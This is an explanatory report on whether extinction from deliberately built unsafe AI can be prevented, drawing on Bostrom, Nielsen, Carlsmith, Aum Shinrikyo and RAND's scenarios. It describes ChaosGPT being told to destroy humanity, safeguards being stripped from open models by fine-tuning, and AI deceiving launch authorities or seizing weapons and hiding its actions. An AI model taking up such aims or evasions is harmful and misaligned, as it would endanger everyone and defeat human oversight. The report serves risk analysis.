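# Can AI-driven extinction be prevented when someone builds unsafe AI on purpose?

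## The question, and why having a safe AI does not settle it

AI safety is the study of how advanced artificial intelligence could do serious harm and how people might prevent it. Much of the field works on alignment, making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Superintelligence, also called artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI substantially more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Alignment matters most for such a system because people may be unable to correct it or switch it off once they discover that its goals are wrong.

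Most of this work assumes developers who want a safe system but might fail to build one. In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) argued instead that malevolence by design was the most important problem, because someone who sets out to make a harmful system can also give it every other kind of flaw. This report is about the deliberate builder, meaning a person, group or state that knowingly builds an AI system meant to destroy humanity, or that accepts this outcome. The question is whether anyone could stop such a builder and every later one.

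Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016) gave an early treatment of the problem in *Unethical Research*. They knew of hundreds of papers on making a safe machine and none on how someone would design a malevolent one. Their paper contains no experiments, and they reasoned mostly by inverting safety advice. A malicious designer, they argued, would work in secret, keep the code closed and do everything possible to prevent an international oversight board from forming. They also recognized that widely shared code is risky because it lets people without much skill convert a safe system into a dangerous one. Their list of likely culprits includes doomsday cults, but also militaries, monopolists and criminals, most of whom want power or money and would lose both if humanity died. Their term "malevolent AI" therefore covers much more than AI meant to cause extinction.

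### What counts as deliberate

Three cases need separating, because they call for different skills and different defences.

Someone could build an AI to kill everyone, and a crude attempt has already been made. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes how, one month after the release of the language model GPT-4, an open-source project turned it into an autonomous agent named ChaosGPT and instructed it to "destroy humanity". The agent collected material on nuclear weapons and posted tweets, but got no further because it could not plan over long periods, hack computers or spread. An AI is usually called aligned if it faithfully does what its maker wants, even if its maker wants to kill everyone. The builder of a more capable successor would therefore need alignment as much as any company does, because the AI would have to stay fixed on the builder's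 goal.

Someone could instead release a powerful AI with no controls on it and accept that humans may die out. This requires no success at alignment. Hendrycks and colleagues think that uncontrolled agents could cause mass destruction even if nobody told them to harm people. The person who releases them may believe he is doing good, for instance if he regards AI as humanity's rightful successor.

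Or the AI may have no hostile aim and simply obey someone who wants a means of mass killing. Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, imagines a doomsday cultist who asks a superintelligence for a virus as contagious as measles and as lethal as Ebola. The cultist is a user rather than a builder, but his case belongs here because an AI aligned to its user would obey him. Yampolskiy had pointed out that flipping one sign in a system's objective could turn a search for cancer cures into a search for ways to cause cancer. In 2022 researchers did something similar with a program for designing non-toxic drugs, changing it to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Hendrycks and colleagues report that it produced 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents within six hours. A list of candidate molecules is far from a weapon, but the program had worked as instructed. *Frontier AI Safety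 and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an April 2026 statement in which an international group of experts warned that AI is lowering the expertise needed for biological misuse.

Accidents and reckless races differ from deliberate attempts to cause extinction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts malicious use and malfunctions in separate classes and files loss of control under malfunctions. Hendrycks and colleagues add a class for competitive pressure, in which developers cut corners because their rivals do. These groups differ in what would make them stop. Better evidence of the danger would stop a developer who is about to cause an accident. A developer in a race may already know the danger, and would stop if the rival did. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, illustrates the race with the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme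 to build the atomic bomb. If careful calculation had shown a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere, and ten more years of study would have settled the matter, the project's leaders would presumably have wanted to wait. They might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Hitler would not wait. Neither evidence nor a treaty gives a deliberate builder such a reason to stop. The distinction is blurry in practice, since people in a race also accept some risk to everyone, but a person who expects extinction and would go ahead even without a rival is clearly acting deliberately.

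### Easy nukes and the vulnerable world

Bostrom's paper is mainly about technology in general, and its central thought experiment concerns physics. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard, annoyed to read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine", went for a walk and conceived the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if people could have made one by arranging a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

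Szilard would have tried secrecy, but his colleagues would not have stopped publishing without a reason, and giving the reason would have revealed the secret. Suppose he persuaded President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outright. The government would close the university departments, and the dismissed physicists would wonder why. Some would work it out, and one of them would talk. Scientists abroad would also discover it for themselves. The government could try to control the ingredients, but no civilization can give up metal, and broken glass is everywhere. After a few cities had been destroyed, people would probably accept paid informants, police raids on private homes and execution on the spot for possessing banned materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build a bomb.

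It is hard to say how contrived this is. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) calculated that the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost about $50,000 as electricity, at about 5 cents a kilowatt-hour. Nuclear weapons are rare because fissile material is scarce, evidently not because energy is expensive. Nobody in 1933 had any control over that scarcity.

From the story Bostrom draws a general claim, the vulnerable world hypothesis. If technological development continues, he proposes, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He gives that condition three features:

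- States have limited capacity for preventive policing, which means stopping a forbidden act before someone carries it out. They cannot reliably intercept an individual or small group, even when more than 99 per cent of the population abhors the act.
- The world has limited capacity for global governance. No dependable mechanism solves coordination problems between states, least of all where they see vital security interests at stake.
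- Motives are diverse. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few actors, whom Bostrom names the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Easy nukes are the model for a Type-1 vulnerability, which exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely under those conditions. Accidents and arms races are classed separately, as Type-0 and Type-2a. The more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to use and still count as Type-1. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities might escape. If the same five people could make a pathogen in a year that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably end within a few years.

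If *N* people are able to use a technology for an attack and a fraction *p* of them are willing to, the expected number of attackers is *Np*. Disaster follows when *Np* exceeds the number of attacks needed to cause it. That number is in the hundreds for city-destroying bombs, but it is one for an AI able to kill everyone. In the AI case, the chance that nobody acts is (1 − *p*)^*N*, assuming that ability and willingness are unrelated. Bostrom finds it plausible that *p* is higher than one in a million. If it is exactly one in a million, the chance of at least one attempt is about 0.1 per cent with a thousand capable people, and an attempt is nearly certain with ten million.

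A great deal therefore depends on *N*. For AI, the best-known measure of what limits *N* is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). As long as a dangerous system needs an enormous amount of compute, only a few companies and states can build one. Nielsen concedes in his 2025 essay that the first superintelligence will probably be extremely expensive, and so will not be a cheap "recipe for ruin", his term for a simple and easily executed means of ending humanity. He expects the cost to fall afterwards. If he is right, AI could start outside the Type-1 category and move into it later, even if nobody discovers a new way to destroy anything.

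Bostrom defines "devastation" as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts for over a decade. This threshold suits his purpose, which is to ask what danger would justify drastic policing, since a person who dislikes surveillance might well accept it to prevent the repeated destruction of whole regions. But the threshold is lower than extinction, so evidence for his main hypothesis need not show that anyone could kill everybody. Easy nukes would meet this definition, for example, but Nielsen doubts that they would directly threaten humanity's existence on their own. Bostrom does define a separate existential version of the hypothesis, but even this includes the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects as well as literal extinction.

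Bostrom does not say whether the hypothesis is true, only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In his 2023 notes, Nielsen describes an opposing "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that such near-inevitable ruin is extremely unlikely even if the world stays semi-anarchic. He treats the two hypotheses as ends of a range. By 2025 he leaned towards thinking the world is vulnerable, but he also reported a long exchange with an acquaintance he greatly respects who finds this extremely unlikely, and said that neither of them could prove his case. The disagreement is between intuitions about undiscovered technology, and nothing now known settles it.

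A vulnerable world need not be a doomed one. Bostrom lists four routes to stabilization:

- Restrict technological development, so that nobody acquires the dangerous capability.
- Change people's motives, so that the population no longer contains anyone willing to use it.
- Establish preventive policing so effective that it stops even people whom no punishment deters.
- Establish global governance strong enough to make states cooperate when they have every incentive to defect.

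He expects only limited help from restricting technology or reforming motives. A general halt to invention would sacrifice so much that he counts it as an existential catastrophe, though he favours holding back particular dangerous lines of research. He suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. The effect would be small because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require, and the plausible answers span several orders of magnitude. Halving the residual reduces it by only about 0.3 orders of magnitude. If the uncertainty is spread evenly over three to six orders of magnitude, only 5 to 10 per cent of the possibilities lie between the old size and the new one.

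That leaves policing and governance. Bostrom imagines policing in which everyone wears a surveillance device around their neck. He barely discusses the drawbacks because, he says, readers already know them. So he concludes only that a general ability to survive whatever technology emerges would require both policing and governance. He does not try to judge whether that ability is worth the drawbacks.

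### What alignment leaves open

Suppose that alignment research succeeds, and a careful company builds a superintelligence that does as its developers intend and refuses to help murderers. Nielsen argued in an April 2025 essay that the world would still be exposed to anyone who builds one without those restraints. He reasons that a deep understanding of nature can be used for good or harm, as quantum mechanics led to both much of modern medicine and the atomic bomb. People will want AI systems that seek such understanding without limits, and militaries, open-source groups and idealists will disagree about which knowledge is too dangerous. Developers who want fewer restraints can reuse the careful company's methods. Others can remove the restraints from an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Nielsen cites a 2023 experiment in which the biologist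 Kevin Esvelt and colleagues spent a few hundred dollars on further training of an open model and made it far more helpful to someone trying to obtain pandemic agents.

The goal "understand reality as deeply as possible" has a fixed target, but people have to agree on what counts as aligned and keep renegotiating it. Nielsen therefore concludes that unrestricted systems are intrinsically easier to build than aligned ones, and that alignment is unstable unless a single organization rises to "totalitarian dominance".

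He adds that alignment research makes matters worse, because it makes AI a more attractive product and so speeds up the race. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and that made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass market. This second charge is harder to assess, since it depends on how fast the industry would have moved otherwise. The argument about exposure does not depend on this charge, because even if alignment work had no effect on the speed of progress, a builder who did not want a safe system could still ignore it.

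Nielsen gives what he calls "the best skeptical response of all", that societies have always allowed innovation and dealt with the dangers as they appeared. Against an engineered virus, they could control synthesis equipment, screen orders for genetic sequences and deploy the police and intelligence services, with aligned superintelligences to help. He grants that this approach works for most technologies and expects it to work for AI in the short term, but he worries about the speed of advances. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen takes this as a sign of how badly a sudden advance can catch the people in charge off guard.

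The nuclear record supports both sides, though. Leahy was wrong about the physics, but institutions did adapt to some extent. Bostrom counts nine nuclear-armed states and no atomic bomb used in war since 1945. Fire, another of Nielsen's examples, also shows that a society can live with a danger it hasn't eliminated. Starting a fire costs nothing, and the United States spent $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and still lost $55 billion. A rich society can bear that burden. The real disagreement between Nielsen and his imagined sceptic is whether it could bear one a few orders of magnitude heavier, with years to prepare instead of centuries, and neither has much evidence beyond analogy.

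His colleague Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection. The first superintelligence might lead to a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can suppress every threat to its control. The outcome would then depend entirely on whether that one system is aligned. Nielsen replied that alignment would still be a subsidiary goal, and that the market supplies plenty of it. But his own argument makes an exception for a dominant organization, and Byrnes's objection holds in that case. Other people hope that many competing AIs will hold each other in check.

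In the opening essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes solving alignment from achieving "permanent safety". By his definition, someone has solved alignment if they have built superintelligent agents, can safely draw on the agents' main abilities, and have so far avoided a loss of control, in which AIs that nobody meant to seek power end up dominant. Permanent safety would mean that the world is secure from such a loss forever. Carlsmith stresses that solving alignment does not guarantee safety for even the first few decades. By the time a careful developer succeeds, a rogue AI may already be at large, or less careful rivals may hold too much of the world's power.

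Even permanent safety from loss of control, as Carlsmith defines it, would not rule out extinction caused by an AI that did what its makers wanted. He counts an AI as "rogue" only if neither its user nor its designer intended its power-seeking. He says that a ChaosGPT built by a doomsday cult to destroy the world would not qualify, although it would behave just as a rogue AI might.

Carlsmith argues, however, that a developer who had solved alignment could use a safe superintelligent AI to improve governance, build safer successors and address the danger from incautious rivals. He suggests that many of those rivals might change course if someone showed them the risks or shared safety techniques with them, since nearly every actor has reason to avoid losing control. People who build unsafe AI on purpose are the exception. A warning would not deter a cult that wants everyone dead, and the cult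 could use a technique that keeps an AI on its assigned goal for its own purpose. Against such people, the safe AI would have to help through detection, defence or force, and Carlsmith calls ways of stabilizing the world that rely on large amounts of top-down control "quite scary in their own right".

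## Who would build a destructive AI on purpose

Whether detection, defence or force could stop deliberate builders depends partly on who they are and what they want. Research on catastrophic risk has mostly studied weapons. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) uses a thought experiment to show why the users matter too. In world A, almost every citizen has access to many kinds of weapon that could destroy the world, but nobody would ever use them. In world B, there is only one such weapon and a quarter of the population has access to it, but a few people would use it. World A is the better place to live, even though world B looks safer when only the technology is considered.

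However, lists of dangerous people are easy to get wrong. An online typology, *The map of agents which may create x-risks*, separates agents who already have the means to destroy humanity, such as superpowers, from those who have only the will. It puts the jihadist group ISIS and the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement in the second group. But the movement only asks people to stop having children, and someone who wants humanity to die out by consent may be unwilling to kill anyone.

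### Who wants extinction and who would only risk it

In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) examine why anyone outside a government would attack humanity as a whole. They think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's roughly eight billion people, some of whom are severely depressed or delusional, will want to exterminate everyone. Groups that want this are rarer because their members have to share the aim. That usually takes an ideology, and few ideologies would support killing everyone.

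Apocalyptic groups believe that a corrupt world has to end before a better one can begin. Most wait for that to happen, but the dangerous ones think they must start the cataclysm themselves. Even the dangerous groups often expect some people to survive. The radical environmental group RISE, for example, wanted to kill everyone except a small band of enlightened revolutionaries, who would repopulate the Earth. An AI that killed everyone would defeat that purpose. This may not deter such groups much, though, because people who trust a prophecy to save them have no reason to ask whether an AI would spare them.

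Some people think all human life should end, including their own. Some of them want to save the rest of nature. The Gaia Liberation Front, for instance, calls humankind a "virus" and a "cancer" in its manifesto. Others want to prevent suffering. Strong negative utilitarianism is a moral theory that puts reducing suffering above everything else, and in 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out that it seems to recommend a "benevolent world-exploder". Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no violent group that had explicitly adopted the theory.

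Baumgartner (2025), in *Killing for Nothing*, distinguishes three related views by how far they go. Antinatalism, pioneered by the philosopher David Benatar, holds that having children is morally problematic. Benatar argues that a person who never exists does not miss life's pleasures, while every actual life adds suffering to the world. Efilism, from "life" spelt backwards, extends this to all sentient beings and concludes that all life should cease. Promortalists add that it is better for sentient beings to die sooner rather than later, whether or not they choose to. Benatar's argument against having children does not justify killing people who are already alive, but promortalism comes close to doing so.

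Some AI researchers would accept AI as humanity's successor, and their views matter here because they understand the technology. Hendrycks and colleagues quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who has said that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that "we should not resist succession", while granting that AIs "could displace us from existence". They also quote Jürgen Schmidhuber, known for his work on neural networks, who expects that "humans will not remain the crown of creation" and thinks "that's okay". Neither man proposes killing anyone. Someone could approve of eventual replacement and have in mind a peaceful handover lasting centuries, during which everyone now alive dies of old age. A person with this view would be deliberately building destructive AI only if he released a system that he expected to kill people. But the view does remove one reason for caution,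 because a developer who holds it may regard extinction as acceptable.

Extortionists and governments want something that only living people can give them. Bostrom includes extortion among the motives for destroying a city, but a ransom is worthless to someone who dies along with everyone else, so an extortionist with a doomsday AI would hope never to release it. However, his threat has to be credible, so he might build a working system and then lose control of it, or release it in anger when nobody paid.

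A state might reason in a similar way. In 1960 the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn described a "Doomsday Machine" that would automatically destroy all human life if an enemy attacked. He rejected the idea, largely because nobody could control such a machine well enough. A weak government that feared invasion might still want an AI version as a deterrent. It would be risking human extinction for its own survival, as rival states do when they race to build AI.

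David Althaus and Tobias Baumann (2020) worried about people with strong narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits, including Hitler, Stalin and Mao, because they often seek power and often get it. A ruler like this wants subjects, so would more likely use AI to dominate humanity than to end it. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, argues for combining the study of people who might want a catastrophe with Luke Kemp's concept of "Agents of Doom", the powerful states and industries that produce much of the danger while pursuing ordinary goals. The people who most want extinction generally have little power, and the most powerful actors generally have other aims.

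### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the best-known group that tried to bring about an apocalypse. It grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* puts its membership at about 4,000 in 1989 and about 10,000 in Japan by 1995, when it also had offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. Asahara first taught that he and his followers could avert a coming apocalypse. He later taught that they alone would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it. The last change seems to have followed the 1990 parliamentary elections, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won very few votes.

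The cult had money and some relevant skill. The head of its biological weapons programme had studied veterinary medicine and then done doctoral work in virology, and another senior member was a medical doctor. Members bought land in Australia, hoping to mine uranium for nuclear weapons, and acquired a military helicopter from the former Soviet Union. Some went to Serbia to search Nikola Tesla's papers for a machine that could cause earthquakes.

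The cult's biological programme failed. In 1990 it sprayed large volumes of what it hoped was botulinum toxin near the Japanese parliament, the Imperial Palace, Narita airport and two American naval bases. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, and the authorities did not notice. One member reportedly slipped into a production tank and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning. In 1993 the cult tried anthrax, apparently using a vaccine strain that could not cause the disease. Neighbours complained of a foul smell and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the cult's most famous attack. Many of these details come from interviews that Danzig, Sageman and Leighton conducted for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011) with key members, some of them on death row.

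The chemical programme produced the nerve agent sarin, which members released on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, killing thirteen people and injuring thousands. Nielsen describes the chemical and biological efforts together as "especially successful", but that description fits only the chemical effort.

Bleek thinks the cult's biological weapons effort would have failed even without some of its problems. The cult probably never obtained a dangerous organism. If it had, it would have struggled to grow it, and its crude spraying equipment would have infected few people. The cult also had a short attention span and lacked the practical skill in growing and handling organisms that people mostly acquire by working with them. Bleek is not entirely reassured, because he blames the cult's incompetence as much as the difficulty of the task, and a later group may be more competent.

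The cult still returned to biological weapons after every failure. About a dozen members of the inner circle carried out killings and attacks, and each crime made it harder for them to leave. Ordinary members staffed the weapons facilities, often without knowing what they were helping to make. So although the cult was large, it needed only a few members who fully shared its murderous purpose.

### Palm Springs and ChaosGPT

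On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus detonated a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. The Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* attributes the attack to a belief that nobody should be born without their consent and that "non-existence is best". Baumgartner reports that Bartkus described himself as a promortalist and wanted to rid the planet of "the disease we call life".

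The term "nihilistic ideations", which an FBI official used according to CBS News, fits Bartkus's stated beliefs poorly. Baumgartner explains that a nihilist denies that life has any objective moral purpose, while an efilist claims a moral duty to end sentient life because it contains suffering. Someone who kills for fame or revenge can be satisfied with a limited number of victims, but a duty to end all suffering would require killing everyone. Bartkus wanted to end life on Earth but had only the means to wreck one building.

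Investigators also found records from an AI chat application showing that Bartkus had used it to research explosives. So at least one person with an extinctionist ideology has turned to a chatbot for help with violence. The chatbot may not have made a difference, since he might have found the same information elsewhere.

He also seems to have had human help. Prosecutors accused Daniel Park, a 32-year-old from Washington state, of sending him chemicals and staying at his home for two weeks earlier that year. The two men had met in antinatalist forums, according to OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (2025). Park died in custody a few weeks after his arrest, according to AP's *Man charged with supplying chemicals to Palm Springs fertility clinic bomber dies*, so the case never went to trial.

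Creating ChaosGPT, a 2023 agent instructed to destroy humanity, took far less commitment. Whoever ran it risked nothing and may have meant it as a joke or a demonstration. The agent was harmless because it was weak. Many people would probably type such an instruction into a program they believed to be harmless, and not all of them would want to kill anyone. But if the agent were capable, giving it that instruction as a joke could be as dangerous as giving it sincerely.

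### How many people would do it

Bostrom guesses that more than one person in a million can't be deterred, which would mean more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Nobody seems to have measured the proportion.

The evidence gives only a rough lower limit on the share of people who would destroy the world if they could. Aum had about a dozen active killers in a country of about 125 million, or roughly one person in ten million, and they expected to survive. Kallenborn and Ackerman's "handful" of people who want everyone dead would be less than one in a billion. Neither figure is a proper estimate, because people who have no way of destroying the world rarely have reason to reveal whether they would. Bostrom adds that an act becomes more thinkable once somebody has done it, so the first attack could increase that share.

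His one-in-a-million figure also refers to people who would each destroy a city. The motives he lists include ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion and curiosity about what would happen. Extortion and most kinds of revenge make no sense if the weapon kills everyone, so the fraction willing to cause extinction must be smaller. One in a million looks too high for that group, though I have no better evidence than these cases.

 

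Even a much lower figure would not rule out the risk. If only one person in a billion wanted to kill everyone, there would still be about eight such people in the world. If ten million people were able to do it, the chance that at least one of them wanted to would be about 1 per cent, compared with near certainty if one person in a million wanted to.

People who want to destroy humanity are also unlikely to be able to do it. Kallenborn and Ackerman observe that such people's ambitions have historically far exceeded their capabilities, and they rate the likelihood of terrorists causing existential harm as extremely low in the near to medium term. A successful attacker would need intent, competence and the persistence to keep going for years, and few people have all three. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one person in a million has the intent, one in a thousand of those also has the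 competence, and one in ten of that smaller group also has the persistence. In a world of 8 billion people, 8,000 would have the intent, but fewer than one would be expected to have all three.

Nielsen replies that superintelligence may greatly increase "the supply of apocalyptic competence". If AI gave everyone the necessary skill, the same invented numbers would leave 800 people instead of fewer than one. AI could also do the work of a group's other members, so that one person would not need to recruit them. This would weaken a protection that Kallenborn and Ackerman take comfort in, which is that a lone individual would find existential harm much harder to cause than several people working together.

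Something similar may already be happening with other technologies. Nautilus' *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn't Ready* (2019) takes its title from political scientist Daniel Deudney's word for a world in which ever smaller groups can kill ever more people. In its main example, which comes from computer scientist Stuart Russell, three people program a vast fleet of tiny armed drones and kill perhaps a million people. The scenario is hypothetical and falls far short of extinction.

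Nielsen's reply works best for someone who uses an existing AI. Someone who has to build the dangerous system needs considerable competence first, and Kallenborn and Ackerman list unleashing a superintelligence among the acts that demand extremely high levels of technical knowledge. Weaker AI systems could help him acquire that knowledge. How much of what he lacks they can provide depends on how difficult the system is to build.

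### Why halving the residual helps so little

Bostrom estimates that halving the number of willing attackers would do little to reduce the risk, because it is unclear how many attackers a future technology would require.

If the plausible numbers are spread evenly over *k* orders of magnitude, halving the residual lowers the probability of devastation by about 0.30/*k*, as long as the residual is within the plausible range both before and after. The reduction is 10 percentage points for *k* = 3 and 5 for *k* = 6. Under the same assumptions, lowering the probability by 50 percentage points with *k* = 6 would require reducing the residual a thousandfold.

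These are percentage points, and the proportional benefit can be larger. If the residual's size lies in the middle of a range of six orders of magnitude, the probability of devastation falls from 50 to 45 per cent, which cuts the risk by a tenth.

The calculation also assumes that the uncertainty is about how many attacks are needed. One attack is enough with an AI able to kill everyone, so the risk depends on whether anyone able to build it is also willing to. With a thousand capable people and a willing fraction of one in a million, halving that fraction halves the chance of an attempt, from 0.1 to 0.05 per cent. With ten million capable people, the same change lowers the chance only from about 99.995 to 99.3 per cent. Efforts to change people's motives therefore reduce the risk by a far larger proportion while few people can build such a system.

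In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that Bostrom pays too little attention to where the residual comes from. Its membership changes over time, and he proposes that totalitarian regimes and ideologies create a significant fraction of it. He names this effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. Ćirković recommends deradicalization, and warns of a vicious circle in which surveillance meant to stop attackers makes society more oppressive and so produces more of them.

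The mechanism is plausible, but a novel is weak evidence for how common it is. Aum and Bartkus both came from democracies, although Aum itself was highly coercive. Ćirković accepts that deradicalization might never reduce the residual to zero and values it partly as a way to gain time. That is compatible with Bostrom's arithmetic, which covers how much a given reduction would achieve but not how to bring it about.

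### Deterrence and screening

Punishment can deter people who expect to live to face it, such as extortionists, and the threat of retaliation could deter a government. Bartkus died in his own attack, so punishment could not have deterred him. Bostrom concludes that deterrence is inadequate for sufficiently destructive technologies, even if every perpetrator is certain to be caught.

Aum falls in between, because its leaders wanted both to hasten the apocalypse and to survive it. They avoided legitimate suppliers of bacteria for fear that investigators would trace the purchase, which made it harder to get a dangerous strain. When police arrested three leaders for land fraud in 1990, they knew nothing about the cult's weapons, but the cult expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological weapons facilities. It did not resume serious biological work until 1992.

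Screening could help while only a small, identifiable group has the dangerous capability. Bostrom gives the example of a biological discovery that at first only specialists in certain laboratories can use. Closer checks on applicants to those laboratories might lower the risk for a few years. The equivalent for AI would be checks on the staff of the few companies able to train the most capable systems. These checks would have to detect intent, which is hard. Aum's chief biologist had a veterinary degree and had done research in virology, which would have looked like good qualifications. Opinions are also a poor guide to intent. A company that refused to hire anyone who approved of AI succession would turn away peaceful researchers and still miss an applicant who kept quiet about their views.

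Screening the general population is harder still, and would produce many false alarms. The FBI had not been aware of Bartkus. OPB reports that his relatives knew he and Park were "running experiments" in the garage but did not raise any concerns with officials. The authorities had many more chances to stop Aum, whose members had killed a follower who tried to leave, and then a lawyer and his family, years before the subway attack. Bleek suggests that a firm response to lesser crimes may prevent greater ones. That advice suits groups, which have to recruit, buy equipment and keep their members quiet. A lone builder whose AI did the work of accomplices would leave fewer such traces and would have nobody around him who might go to the police.

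## Whether such a system could kill everyone

A person who wants everyone dead and has a capable AI still needs a way to kill everyone. Some people estimate the risk as "p(doom)", their best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some of them mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization. Axios also reports that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of extinction. Researchers can still study what obstacles an attacker would face and how many of them AI removes.

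### Why extinction is harder than mass death

If a disease infects a fraction *a* of the world's *N* people and kills a fraction *f* of those it infects, *N*(1 − *af*) people survive. In a world of eight billion, a disease that infected everybody and killed 99.99 per cent of them would leave 800,000 people alive. If it killed everyone it infected but failed to infect one person in a thousand, eight million would survive. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that even a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,000, an attack would have to kill 99.99995 per cent of humanity.

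The last survivors would also be the hardest to kill, because they would be scattered and aware of the danger. Communities that heard of a deadly pandemic would close themselves off, so *a* would stop rising well before it reached 1.

An AI that depended on human industry would also lose its power stations and data centres if the staff who run them died. That loss would not deter a builder who wants to die along with everyone else, but it could shut the AI down before it had killed everyone, for example with a million people still alive.

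Extinction might still follow from an attack that left many survivors. In a 2025 essay, Nielsen takes little comfort in a virus that kills "only" 50, 90 or 99 per cent of people, because war and the failure of basic infrastructure would kill many of the rest. The survivors would also be less able to withstand the next natural disaster. It is hard to say how much less deadly an attack could therefore be and still cause extinction. People lived in small groups without industry for most of the species' history, although they had skills that most people today lack.

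### RAND's three scenarios

RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025, with Vermeer as lead author. His team consisted of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician. They started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they counted only the death of every human being as extinction. They worked out how an AI might exploit nuclear war, engineered pathogens and climate change, and whether anyone would survive each one.

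Nine countries hold more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. A RAND team concluded that some people would most likely survive even if an AI launched all of them. There are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland, and fires in the places with the most fuel would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) describes three ways the team thought AI could lead to nuclear war. A government could give AI a role in launch decisions, an AI could deceive the people with authority to launch, or it could take control of the weapons without permission. The team found no plausible way for any of these to cause extinction.

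The team found pathogens harder to dismiss. They thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone infected, and that an AI could spread it around the world quickly. The AI would then have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves, or kill them in some other way. The team could not determine whether this was a likely route to extinction, but they could not rule it out.

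Climate change came closest to refuting the team's hypothesis. Warming from carbon dioxide would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat and last for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred megatons of them would make the whole Earth uninhabitable, and notes that people make a greater mass of plastic every year. The team called this a "true extinction threat", but they were unsure what AI would contribute to it. Someone would have to run chemical plants on an enormous scale and hide their purpose from international monitors. A lone builder could not come close to doing this, but perhaps a state or an AI that controlled much of the world's industry could.

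The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of killing everyone
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it is doing for long enough
- the ability to keep operating after the people who maintain it have died.

Vermeer thinks that an AI would need all four to succeed, and that none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident. This is reassuring about accidents, but much less so about deliberate builders, who provide the objective themselves. They can also make the third requirement easier to meet by buying equipment, signing contracts and lying to suppliers on the AI's behalf. They would find it far harder to give the AI control of major industries or robots that could replace human maintenance crews. In the pathogen scenario, the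 team thought the AI would need either human helpers or generally capable robots just to act in the physical world.

Three people worked on the study and looked at three known threats, so their failure to find an easy route to extinction is weak evidence of what a superintelligence might find. They also mostly considered each threat separately, although they accepted that an attacker might combine them. For instance, a pathogen would not have to be more than 99 per cent lethal if nuclear weapons struck the surviving population centres. But some of the obstacles they identified would remain whatever weapons the AI used. Survivors would be scattered and wary, and the AI would still need electricity.

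### Who would intend the killing

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies scenarios by who or what is responsible instead of by weapon. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, define omnicide as the killing of all or almost all humans. They first separate intentional omnicide from unintentional, then divide the intentional cases by whether the intent belongs to a state, an institution, individuals or an AI. They illustrate each case with a story to answer people who ask how AI could end humanity.

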